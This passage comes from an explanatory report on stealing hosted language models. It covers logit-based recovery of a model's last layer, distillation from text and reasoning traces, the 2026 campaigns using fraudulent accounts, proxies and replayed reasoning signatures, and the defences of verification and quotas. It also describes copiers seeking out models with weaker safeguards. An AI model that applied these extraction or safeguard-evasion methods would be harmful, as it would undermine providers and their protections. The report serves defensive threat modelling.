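| C | (2, −1) | (2, −1, 1, 5) |

The logits for C are those for B minus those for A. The logits for any fourth prompt would also be a linear combination of those for A and B, so the rank is two, which is the hidden width. The attacker can use the logits for A and B in place of the columns of W, but cannot recover the original columns, because many other matrices, each paired with different hidden vectors, would produce the same logits.

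With real models, rounding errors make every new vector look slightly independent of the rest. The attacker therefore uses singular value decomposition, which measures how far the data extend in each independent direction, and looks for a sharp drop in these measurements. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden width of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues found the drop at 2,047. Their only large error among six open models was on GPT-2 Small, where they found 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively used only 757 directions.

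Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, tested how noise affects the method on a toy model with a width of 64. The method still recovered the width when the noise was as large as the logits, but the error in the recovered weights grew in proportion to the noise.

### What the 2024 attacks found

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned all the logits. Some did offer logit bias, a setting that lets a customer add a chosen amount to a token's logit, and also showed the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens. Adding a large bias B to token i would bring it into the visible five. The gap between its log-probability and that of a reference token R was then

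lᵢ + B − l_R

because the term that converts logits into probabilities is the same for both tokens and cancels out. Subtracting B gave the difference between the two original logits. By repeating this across the vocabulary, an attacker could reconstruct the whole vector, apart from a constant added to every entry.

With OpenAI's permission, they tried the attack on five of its models as they stood on 1 January 2024.

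| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The costs marked as estimates are for layers that the researchers chose not to extract, to protect the weights.

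The last layer contains a small share of a language model's weights. LLaMA 7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden width of 4,096, so its last layer has about 131 million weights, less than 2% of the total. That layer alone is not enough to run the model, but the hidden width gives a competitor a clue to the model's overall size.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, discovered the same weakness independently. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of token probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo, for less than $1,000, and saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. Designers usually choose powers of two, and faulty outputs can only make the width look larger, so they guessed that the true width was 4,096. They also noted that customers can benefit, because the space that a model's outputs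 occupy works as a signature that an outsider can use to check whether a provider has quietly changed the model.

Google and OpenAI both changed their APIs before Carlini and colleagues published their findings, limiting customers' ability to use logit bias and see log-probabilities in the same query. These limits made the attack more expensive but not impossible. The accompanying blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), dates OpenAI's change to 3 March 2024. Anthropic's API was not vulnerable because it had never offered logit bias.

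Providers have since tightened these restrictions. In June 2025, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* still described OpenAI's API as offering logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2026 most commercial providers had removed logit bias and showed at most the log-probability of the token the model generated.

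Repeated sampling and response times can still give a rough estimate of a model's size. Ellis and colleagues sampled from the same prompts many times until they had scores for a shared set of tokens, then estimated the hidden width from the rank of the matrix of scores. They also estimated the number of layers and parameters from the time a model took to produce its first token. On 32 open models, the width estimate was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the average errors in the layer and parameter estimates were as high as about 53%. The attack also needs more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters, which would cost over $200,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. By comparison, finding the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo cost a few hundred dollars in 2024.

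Hiding probabilities while keeping logit bias is also unsafe. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) showed that floating-point rounding can reveal logits through the chosen tokens alone. A separate test in the paper, which also used only the chosen tokens, recovered the whole last layer of a small language model, with the same ambiguity about the columns as in the toy case. A reviewer should therefore ask which settings an API accepts as well as which scores it returns.

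### Why the attack stops at one layer

No query attack published up to October 2026 has recovered the full weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), or any layer below the last in a commercial language model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* answers "Probably not" to the question of whether its attack could be extended to a whole model. The rank argument works because the last layer only multiplies and adds. The layers below it also contain non-linear steps, and a single such step breaks the argument.

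Some weights have no effect on the answers, which Khilar identifies as a more basic obstacle. In one toy model with a single extra layer, an attacker could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix without altering any output, so no number of queries could recover them. The share is so high because the toy model's inputs vary in only eight directions, which makes the figure weak evidence about real models. Some of the same ambiguity will still exist in any large network.

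The limits on what can be recovered from a model's answers protect the provider's exact weights better than they protect the product. Someone copying the model does not need weights that never affect an answer, and may not need any of the original weights if another model can learn to give similar answers.

### Training a student on the answers

In distillation, the attacker's model is the student and the hosted model is the teacher. Many capable models are free to download, so the attacker can usually start with a student that already reads and writes well.

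Let p(t) be the teacher's probability that the next token is t, and q(t) the student's. If the attacker could see all the teacher's probabilities, training would minimise

loss = −Σ p(t) ln q(t)

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Training adds up this loss over every position in the collected answers. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If the attacker sees only the text, they know which token y the teacher produced at each position but not how likely the alternatives were. Training then minimises

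loss = −ln q(y)

which rewards the student for giving a high probability to the token the teacher chose.

Suppose the teacher completes "The payment was" with "blocked" at a probability of 0.7, "declined" at 0.2 and "refused" at 0.1, while the student's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the attacker sees the full probabilities, the loss is 0.89, and one example moves all three of the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If the attacker sees only text, each answer provides a single word, and the loss is 0.69 if that word is "blocked" and 1.61 if it is "refused". Over many answers, the text-only loss also averages 0.89, so both methods train the student towards the same probabilities, but text-only training needs more answers.

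*SODA* (2026), which proposes a distillation method, assumes that in practice models such as GPT-5 and Claude can be distilled only from their text output. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) describes a small-scale example that used 4,000 teacher responses per student. Training changed only a small set of added weights, which kept the cost down. The teachers ran at a low temperature, which favours the most likely tokens, so the students learned the teachers' usual answers more than the full range of possible answers.

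### Reasoning traces and agent transcripts

A final answer can teach a student model little about how the teacher model reached it. For example, a one-line fix for a difficult bug shows what to change but not how the teacher worked it out. A reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its final answer, may contain thousands of tokens showing the method, and the student can be trained on every one of them.

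Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have responded by withholding their models' full reasoning traces or showing only a summary, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026). The researchers still recovered what appeared to be the hidden traces from all three companies' models through ordinary API access, and reported the flaw to the companies. The result concerns text the models had written, not their weights.

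*TraceForge* (2026) compared student models trained on the same questions and answers but with different reasoning traces. In two comparisons, students trained on its specially written traces scored 3.7 and 7.1 points higher than students trained on the teacher's own. The paper's explanation is that students learn best from reasoning in a style they already know. If so, hiding the original traces gives a provider only partial protection, because a copier might be able to write substitutes to go with the visible answers.

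An agent transcript records the commands a model gave, their results and what the model did next. The coding agent's transcript could show the model running a test, reading the error, opening the right file and trying again. A student model trained on such transcripts can learn when to use a tool and how to recover from a mistake, which finished code doesn't show. The attacker can also select good training examples by keeping only the sessions in which the tests finally passed.

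Agent transcripts are harder to hide than reasoning because the client has to receive each command to run it. Even if a provider hides every reasoning trace, its agent customers still get a detailed record of how the model works through a task.

### How close a student gets

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), an early study, tested open models trained to imitate systems such as ChatGPT. Imitation improved the models' style and ability to follow instructions, but they still fell short on factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Human raters had trouble noticing these weaknesses, so an imitation could seem much closer to the original than it was. The paper concluded that a company could protect its lead by training a powerful base model (the general model before any fine-tuning), but that a rival with an equally good base model could easily imitate the rest.

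More recent experiments show larger gains on problems with checkable answers. *Watermark Basins* (2026) used a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters as the teacher and a general model with 3 billion as the student. The study generated 5,000 reasoning traces and discarded those that were repetitive, incomplete or led to a wrong answer. Training on the rest raised the student's scores well above their starting level on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on the harder Math-500.

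These findings are compatible with the scepticism of 2023. The student models in *Watermark Basins* learned from worked solutions, and a program could remove the wrong ones. Both help with the kind of problem solving that earlier imitation failed to teach. A student can also improve without matching its teacher. Progress in maths is weak evidence of progress in factual knowledge, because a student can apply a method learned from a few thousand examples to new problems but has to learn unrelated facts one by one.

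A student model's size limits how many facts it can store. Ellis and colleagues describe a 2026 method that estimates a model's parameter count from how many obscure facts it has stored, on the principle that storing more facts takes more parameters. If that principle holds, a student much smaller than its teacher will lack much of the teacher's knowledge no matter how many answers the attacker buys, though this may hardly matter for a coding or maths product.

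Learned copies also have limited fidelity. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* cites an experiment in which the best copy agreed with the original only 93.4% of the time, even though the copier had all of the original's training data and training settings. According to *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, this is partly because training involves chance, including small variations in how graphics chips calculate, so even the original's owner could not train exactly the same model twice.

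If an attacker trains a student model only on the teacher's correct answers, the student can't learn the teacher's mistakes, so it may become more accurate while agreeing with the teacher less. This suits a competitor who wants an accurate model, but a fraud ring would keep the wrong answers because it wants to find mistakes it can exploit.

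## Extraction campaigns seen so far and what they gained

Experiments have shown that a student model can learn useful skills from a few thousand answers. During 2026, American AI companies reported that rivals were collecting millions of answers. Nearly all the public evidence comes from those companies or the US government, and it consists mostly of counts and descriptions, without the logs an outsider would need to check them.

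### The February 2026 disclosures

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges, each presumably a prompt and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was about 670 per account, so no single account needed unusually high usage.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities sought | Grounds for naming the company |
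|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its public product plans |

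DeepSeek sent less than 1% of the traffic, but its prompts show that a copier can get more than sample answers from a hosted model. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a completed answer, which produces text much like a hidden reasoning trace. In others, it had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. Grades are useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from their scores. A model trained this way learns from Claude's judgement and may never see Claude's own solution.

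Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which suggests MiniMax had built a system to collect answers from whichever Claude model was best.

One of the reseller proxies that the companies used ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in all three attributions, citing IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, other companies' observations of the same actors. A match between metadata and a named researcher would be strong evidence, but the disclosure does not include the matches.

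OpenAI had made a similar accusation on 12 February, in a memo to the US House of Representatives' select committee on China. According to a Reuters report in The News, OpenAI said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees reaching its models through "obfuscated third-party routers", and that the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically for distillation. A Bloomberg report on the memo in the Taipei Times (2026) quoted OpenAI's complaint that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories. Two providers accused DeepSeek separately within two weeks, which makes a simple misattribution less likely.

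Google published Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's memo. It describes frequent extraction attempts by researchers and private companies around the world, without naming any. In the one case it details, someone sent Google's Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts and tried to make it reveal its full reasoning by instructing it which language to think in. The range of questions suggested an attempt to copy that reasoning in languages other than English. Google recognised the attack in real time and reported that it had protected the reasoning traces. There is no sign in this case that anyone obtained a useful copy.

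### Later disclosures

The White House took up the accusation in April in a memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, covered in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 10 June, Anthropic wrote to two US senators about Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that develops the Qwen models. According to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026), the letter said that operators linked to Alibaba had used some 25,000 fake accounts to conduct about 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

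Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gave much higher numbers and accused seven Chinese companies. It included counts for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | Passed its own customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the exchanges |
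| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Did the same with selected users of coding agents |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Used Claude to clean up reasoning traces it had taken from Claude |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its users' saved conversations through Claude |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods. If the June letter was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came in the eight weeks after 5 June, at about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day before. Either Alibaba more than tripled its pace after Anthropic found the campaign, or Anthropic missed most of the traffic at first, and both possibilities cast doubt on a provider's ability to stop a determined copier.

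Each account sent few requests on average. On its busiest day, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests from more than 3,500 accounts, or fewer than 860 per account. By comparison, the company with the coding agent allows its single API key 2,000 requests a day. Moonshot spread almost 300,000 requests over 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period, or fewer than six per account per day. A per-account limit high enough for normal work would not have stopped either campaign.

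Moonshot and DeepSeek also found a way around Anthropic's practice of hiding Claude's full reasoning. With each answer, the API returned a "thinking signature", which it uses to look up the hidden trace when the conversation continues. The companies saved the signature, opened a new session and had Claude turn the signature back into text. Researchers have recovered apparent reasoning traces in tests, and the Moonshot and DeepSeek cases are evidence that real campaigns do so too.

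The other two companies got answers through intermediaries. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from services that logged users' conversations with Claude. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller proxy that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect the conversations. A company that buys transcripts needs no account with the provider, and the original queries come from people doing ordinary work.

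These methods also put the client at risk. If the company with the coding agent bought its access through an intermediary, the sandbox would allow traffic to the intermediary's address, and the intermediary could save the company's code and sell it as training data. Anthropic also reports that resellers often use API keys stolen from legitimate businesses.

Two days before Anthropic's report, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses six companies, including StepFun, which is not among Anthropic's seven, of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Some of the detail is unreliable. The agencies date DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the sources they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September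 2025. R1 itself came out in January 2025. DeepSeek later updated both of its models, which may explain part of the list, but the agencies' dates still conflict.

### Replies to the accusations

The accused companies have said little in public. DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about OpenAI's memo. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) covered the June letter for the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which had not received a reply from Alibaba when the article was published. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime. He called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and described distillation as a standard way to compress models. Less than three months later, Anthropic also accused SenseTime.

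The Chinese government has answered more directly. Its embassy in Washington denied the accusations in the spring, according to TechRadar. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that the commerce ministry called the September advisory groundless. The ministry said distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and accused the US of a double standard. It had already said in July that many American firms had distilled Chinese models. Chen and Li add that the advisory offered no evidence. That criticism is partly fair to the advisory, which has conflicting dates, but less so to Anthropic, which described specific methods and periods. The ministry's reply, as Chen and Li report it, defends distillation in general and does not address the fraudulent accounts.

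Western critics have mostly accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, describes a sceptical reaction online and notes that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. Hypocrisy would affect how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but not whether the campaigns took place.

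### Gaps in the record

The disclosures include only the campaigns that a provider noticed and chose to publicise. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate in April 2026 that the leading companies' efforts to detect and prevent misuse had had "mixed success". A copier who sent fewer queries, varied them more or bought transcripts could easily be missing from the disclosures. They therefore cannot show what share of campaigns providers catch, or whether the Chinese companies are typical of those who attempt extraction.

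The known campaigns may also look larger than they were. Alibaba used Claude for ordinary engineering as well, such as building its training systems, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean data it already had. The number of exchanges is therefore a poor measure of how much training material each company gained.

The companies making these accusations also have interests at stake, though that doesn't make their counts false. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) calls Google's report a self-assessment in which Google presents itself as both victim and hero. Anthropic has long supported limits on chip exports to China, and in its February disclosure it cites the campaigns as a further argument for those limits.

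The reported campaigns are enough reason for a provider of a well-known language model to expect extraction attempts. They provide almost no evidence about the risk to the company's fraud classifier, because every named target is a large general-purpose model. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that a competitor could copy a custom model built for financial analysis, but it cites no case. Small providers may be missing from the record because they have fewer attackers or because nobody checks their logs.

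### What a campaign costs

The cost of the answers is the number of exchanges multiplied by the tokens per answer and the price per token. The disclosures do not give an average length, so the table uses an assumed average of 3,000 output tokens per exchange. It shows the cost at $15 and $25 per million tokens because prices vary between models and change often.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Output tokens | Cost at $15 | Cost at $25 |
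|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, February disclosure | 16 million | 48 billion | $720,000 | $1.2 million |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 453 billion | $6.8 million | $11.3 million |
| Five companies, September report | 190 million | 570 billion | $8.5 million | $14.2 million |

These totals exclude input, which can be long when an agent sends code files and the results of earlier commands. If each exchange included 20,000 input tokens at an assumed $5 per million, it would cost another ten cents. Alibaba's bill at the higher output price would then rise from $11.3 million to $26.4 million, before any discount for repeated input.

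The copiers may well have paid less than this. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. When a reseller used stolen cards or API keys, someone else paid. The estimate is therefore accurate only to within a factor of several, but that is enough to compare it with the cost of training.

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, an article in favour of sanctions, says American laboratories have invested billions of dollars in training compute. If a single frontier model cost $1 billion, the answers in the February disclosure would have cost about 0.1% of that, and those in the September report no more than about 1.5% at the output prices in the table. A finished copy would cost more, because the copier also has to pay for staff, for filtering the answers and for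 training the student.

The US agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the true cost of distilled data. At $15 per million tokens, DeepSeek would have had to buy about 124 million exchanges to double that figure. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would have cost about $7,000. Nobody has published how much DeepSeek collected before it released V3 and R1, but the purchase price was probably a small part of the total cost. The agencies' argument is stronger if "true cost" means what DeepSeek would have spent to develop the same abilities independently.

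### How much distillation contributed

Anthropic claimed in February that the accused companies' rapid advances depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The US agencies went further and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The companies' own behaviour is the broadest support for these claims. Alibaba shifted its traffic to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first, which suggests it found the answers useful.

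Anthropic also states that Alibaba used the transcripts to train three generations of Qwen models. In Anthropic's own experiments, distillation significantly improved coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. The report gives no scores for these experiments, so readers cannot tell how large the gains were or how good the student model was before distillation.

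The evidence about DeepSeek's R1 is older and less direct. Just Security recounts that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. In written testimony to the House select committee in April 2026, Mahmood called R1 the product of a distillation attack and noted that DeepSeek's paper describes using external data to improve the model. That data could include a rival model's answers, but also many other things.

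Outside commentators who accept that distillation helped tend to claim less for it than the agencies do. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, who calls it "part of the reason" for Chinese progress. It also cites the Brookings Institution, a think tank, for the view that distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories come close to American performance with much less computing power. Even Kratsios's memo, as ASIS International summarises it, claims only that distilled products can appear comparable on selected benchmarks.

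The argument that distillation explains little rests mainly on the importance of chips. Lawfare reports that DeepSeek's V4 model was late because an attempt to train it on Huawei's chips failed and the company had to go back to Nvidia's. A Chinese technology blogger blamed the model's lack of image and audio abilities on shortages of computing power and cash. If training on rivals' answers were enough to produce a leading model, these shortages should have mattered less. The 2023 study of imitation models also supports this argument, since it found that a copier needs a strong base model, and building one takes a lot of computing power.

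DeepSeek estimates that its V4 model trails the best models by three to six months, and Just Security puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at about seven months. Extraction could explain such a gap, because a company that learns from its rivals' answers has to wait for their models to come out, but so could having fewer chips, which also slows development.

A proper test of distillation's effect would be to train the same model twice, with and without the collected answers. Only the accused companies could do this with their own models, and they have no reason to publish the result. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector. Given the laboratory results and the effort the companies made, distillation probably sped up their progress in coding, tool use and reasoning.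 The agencies have not published the evidence needed to support their claim that it was the core of the companies' development.

### Whether copies lose safeguards

A copy could be dangerous even if it contributed little to its maker's general progress. In February, Anthropic said distilled models were "unlikely" to keep the original's safeguards, and in September it said without qualification that the safeguards do not transfer. How far this is true depends on the safeguard. Account bans and separate filters for dangerous requests are outside the model, so training on its answers does not copy them. The model itself produces refusals, so a copy could learn to refuse if its training data included enough examples, but a copier who wants useful answers will probably remove them.

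The student model's maker can add its own safeguards, so Just Security is more cautious than Anthropic and says only that the original guardrails "do not necessarily transfer". But if the maker releases the weights, anyone who downloads them can train the model to stop refusing requests.

Anthropic also claims that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the collected exchanges contain little about either. This is plausible because general reasoning helps with many tasks, but Anthropic has published no figures to support it. Its account of Zhipu shows that the teacher's safeguards still make a difference. Zhipu tried to collect cybersecurity answers from Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best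 model, both of which they judged to have weaker safeguards.

The company's fraud classifier only returns a score and has no refusals to lose, so this harm does not arise from copying it.

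## Limiting who can query a model and what each answer reveals

The companies accused of copying Claude needed accounts, a way to spread queries thinly across them, and answers detailed enough to train on. A provider can try to restrict all three in advance. MITRE links each mitigation in ATLAS to the techniques it works against. Of the five preventive controls most likely to appear in a threat model, only two are linked directly to Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002).

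| Mitigation | What the provider does | Link to Extract AI Model |
|---|---|---|
| Control Access to AI Models and Data in Production (AML.M0019) | Verifies users, requires authentication and monitors queries | Only through the parent technique, AML.T0024 |
| Limit AI Service Query Volume and Rate (AML.M0004) | Caps the number and speed of requests | Yes |
| Predictive AI Output Obfuscation (AML.M0002) | Returns less information, or less precise information | Yes |
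| Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest (AML.M0005) | Restricts who can reach stored models and training data | No |
| Encrypt Sensitive Information (AML.M0012) | Encrypts stored models and other sensitive data | No |

A control may still help against a technique that ATLAS does not link it to. MITRE links AML.M0019 to the parent technique, explaining that attackers can use unrestricted API access to build a training dataset, which is a fair description of extraction. A threat model can therefore cite AML.M0019 against extraction if it names the parent technique as the reason.

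### Identity and region

An API key is enough to authenticate a request, which means tying it to an account. Verification ties that account to a real person or firm and may take identity documents, a payment method or a company registration. Almost every commercial API already requires a key, so the provider mainly has to decide whether and how to verify accounts.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. It published no figures on the effect. The Alibaba campaign, which ran through thousands of accounts, began about two months later, so the stricter checks did not stop a large, well-funded copier. They may have deterred smaller copiers, but the public record would not show whether they did.

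Two ATLAS case studies describe how to beat identity checks that are stricter than most software companies use. In AML.CS0033, an exercise, researchers at the security company iProov inserted face-swapped video into a phone's facial recognition check. They passed even the liveness tests, meant to confirm that a real person is in front of the camera. AML.CS0034 concerns ProKYC, a tool sold to criminals that produces fake identity documents and deepfake selfie videos. Both cases involve the kind of check that banks and cryptocurrency exchanges use, and neither involves an AI provider. They suggest that a provider should treat verification as a way to make each false account more expensive. Verification also doesn't stop someone from using a stolen account, because its real owner has already passed the check.

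Regional restrictions exclude customers by location or ownership. Anthropic does not sell commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. A provider can estimate a customer's location from billing details and network addresses, but it has to research who owns the customer to enforce the rule on subsidiaries. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the accused companies evaded such restrictions through resellers known as "transfer stations". The agencies say the companies also used services that automatically obscure information about the user, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked the first. A restriction therefore has to cover every cloud platform that sells the model, or the traffic will move to the platform with the weakest checks.

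These controls burden honest users in different ways. A developer in an excluded country loses access, while one elsewhere may have to hand over documents and wait for approval. The company with the coding agent would probably go through verification once and then forget about it.

The company can verify customers more easily for its fraud classifier than it could for a mass-market language model. The classifier's customers are merchants who sign contracts, so the company can look each one up in a business register before issuing a key. A genuine merchant could still decide to train a rival product. The company also can't identify a shopper who tests payments at a merchant's checkout, because the shopper never opens an account with the company.

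### Query limits

MITRE revised AML.M0004 on 31 July 2026. The mitigation now recommends limiting queries by user, API key, customer organisation or device, using both short-term limits on bursts and simultaneous requests and longer-term quotas. It also advises providers to watch for distributed requests, account rotation and stolen credentials, and warns that limits may not protect against attacks that need few requests.

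A simple formula shows what a quota does to a copier who can open more accounts. If the copier wants N answers, each account can send q queries a month, and each account stays open for m months, then the copier needs at least

accounts = N / (qm)

The 24,000 accounts that Anthropic disclosed in February averaged 667 exchanges each. Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted, but if they lasted three months, each account averaged about 222 queries a month. The copiers could then have stayed within any higher monthly cap by spreading their queries evenly, without opening another account. A cap of 100 a month would have required about 53,000 accounts, a little over twice as many as they had.

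| Cap per account per month | Accounts needed for 16 million exchanges in three months | Accounts needed for 151 million exchanges in three months |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 89 | 839 |
| 1,000 | 5,300 | 50,300 |
| 100 | 53,300 | 503,300 |

The larger total is the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba between May and July. The top row uses the cap that the company set for its own coding agent, 2,000 requests a day. A provider that wants customers who run such agents has to allow at least that many. At that level, fewer than 100 accounts could have collected everything in the February disclosure. At 100 queries a month, the agent could use up its quota in little more than an hour of steady work. No single cap can both serve these customers and limit extraction, although a provider can start new accounts on a low limit and raise it as they build a history.

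The formula gives the minimum number of accounts. Resellers mix copying with other customers' requests, which use up part of each account's allowance, so the copier needs more. Bans also raise the number. If the provider closed each account after one month instead of three, the copier would need 160,000 accounts at the lowest cap. A monthly quota alone helps little, because a new account can use its whole allowance in the first few minutes. A daily limit spreads the queries out and gives the provider time to close the account before the copier has collected many answers.

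The effect of a query cap depends on how much an account costs. At $15 per million output tokens, the answers collected in the February campaigns would have cost around $720,000. Under a cap of 100 queries a month, the copiers would also have needed 53,000 accounts, adding about $53,000 at $1 each. If identity checks raised the price of an account to $20, the accounts would cost more than $1 million and the total bill would more than double. Quotas and identity checks are therefore much more effective together than separately, though even the higher bill is small compared with the cost of developing a leading model.

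A cap can also slow a copier down. With 24,000 accounts, each limited to 100 queries a month, collecting 16 million answers would take almost seven months. By then the provider may have released a better model, and the copier would have to either finish collecting answers from the old one or start again with the new one.

The provider also has to base its usage limits on how much training material a copier can collect. A cap on requests does little if a copier can put 20 maths problems into one prompt. For a language model, output tokens are a closer measure. For the fraud classifier, the company should count payments rather than calls, in case customers can submit payments in bulk.

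*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a copier's query budget, the number of API calls they can make, from their data budget, the number of different prompts they have. Good prompts take effort to write, so a copier may have more calls than prompts and can use the spare calls to repeat questions that the model got wrong. A copier with fewer calls than prompts can send only the most informative ones. A quota reduces the query budget, but the copier drops the least useful queries first, so halving the number of answers probably removes less than half of the benefit.

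Quotas protect the fraud classifier against some extraction attacks but not others. They cannot protect a logistic regression, which a merchant could copy with fewer queries than it sends in an ordinary day. An attack like the one on LeNet-5, by contrast, takes 2.1 billion queries. If each merchant could check 50,000 payments a month, an attacker would need 3,500 merchant accounts to send that many in a year, and a company with a few hundred customers would notice. Training a copy on 50,000 stored scores falls between these cases, and one merchant could collect those scores in a month.

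A limit on the merchant's account is a poor way to stop the fraud ring at the checkout, because it would turn away honest shoppers on a busy day and do little about one person trying many slightly different payments. A limit per card or per device, which MITRE's wording allows for, would affect fewer honest shoppers.

### Scores, labels and logits

Under AML.M0002, MITRE advises providers to return only what the application needs. A provider can reduce the precision of scores, show fewer results or use broader categories. For example, the fraud classifier might return "suspicious" without distinguishing a stolen card from a hijacked account.

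Rounding is the mildest of these changes, and on a simple model it achieves very little. The two-feature logistic regression that gave up its parameters to three queries had weights of 1 and 3 and a constant of −2. Someone who repeats the same three queries with rounded scores would calculate these values:

| Score precision | Scores returned | w₁ | w₂ | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three decimal places | 0.119, 0.269, 0.731 | 1.00 | 3.00 | −2.00 |
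| Two decimal places | 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 | 1.00 | 2.99 | −1.99 |
| One decimal place | 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 | 1.35 | 3.04 | −2.20 |

Two decimal places make almost no difference to the copy, but one decimal place causes noticeable errors. The copy would start blocking payments made at home at about $1,630, while the original starts at $2,000.

The copier can remove most of this error with more queries. They increase the amount of a payment until the rounded score changes from 0.4 to 0.5, where the true score is 0.45 and z is about −0.2. The change from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a second amount, where z is about 0.2. A third search, which varies the distance instead, gives the last equation. If each search takes ten steps, about 30 queries recover all three parameters to within about 2%. Rounding to one decimal place therefore multiplies the number of queries by ten, but 30 is still far too few for a quota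 to stop the attack.

Returning only a label, such as "fraud" or "not fraud", reveals even less. This made Tramèr and colleagues' attacks take up to 100 times longer, but a fraud ring can still learn which payments pass.

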